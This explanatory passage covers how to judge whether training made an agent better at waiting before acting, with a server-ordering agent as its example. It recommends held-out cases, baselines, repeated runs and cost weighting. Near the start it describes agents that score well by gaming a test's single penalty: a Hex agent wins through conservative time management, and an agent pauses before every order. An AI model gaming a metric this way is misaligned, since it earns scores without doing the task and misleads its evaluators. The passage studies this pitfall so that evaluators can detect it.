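If a test has only one serious penalty, an agent can score well by habitually avoiding it. Muppidi and colleagues tried a version of the board game Hex in which a player who runs out of time loses immediately. Their agent averaged 0.89, where 1 means winning every game, against an opponent that always planned for as long as possible. They concluded that it could win largely by managing its time conservatively, without playing better Hex. In their main version, a player who runs out of time continues with quick reflex moves, and the agent averaged 0.58. Similarly, if ordering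 too early is the only serious mistake in a test of waiting, an agent will score well by pausing for a long time before every order.

### Deciding whether the training worked

With these cases and measures, a designer can compare the agent before and after training:

1. Set aside families of cases that the agent hasn't trained on, including some with unfamiliar delays.
2. Run the old agent, the new agent, a program that never orders, one that orders at every high reading, and the best fixed pause.
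3. Repeat every case several times. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.5's result changed between three identical runs on 16 percent of the tasks that called for restraint, and Kimi K2.5's on 37 percent, although their overall scores moved by only about 3 points.
4. Compare needless orders at equal lateness.

The last step checks whether the new agent is merely slower than the old one. *PRISM* (2026), which studies assistants that decide whether to interrupt, makes a similar check by comparing false alarms between systems that respond to the same share of real needs. For the server agent, the designer can add a pause to the old agent so that it acts as late on average as the new one. If the old agent then places as few needless orders as the new one, the training worked no better than adding a pause.

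The designer needs many cases to detect a small difference between agents. With about 100 independent cases for each agent, a fall in needless orders from 20 to 10 percent would be twice its standard error.

If the new agent places fewer needless orders but also places necessary ones later, the designer has to put a price on both needless orders and delay. Suppose a needless order costs $30 and a minute of overload costs $2. In 100 cases where the agent should hold off, the new agent places 10 fewer needless orders, which saves $300. In 100 cases where it should order, it does so two minutes later on average, which costs $400, so the training made the agent worse on this test.

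But a balanced test doesn't show how often each situation occurs in use. If the agent should hold off nine times as often as it should order, then in 1,000 real cases the training saves $2,700 in needless orders and costs $400 in lateness. The designer should weight the results by how common each kind of case is and track the rare kinds separately, since an agent that has become passive may go a long time without needing to act.
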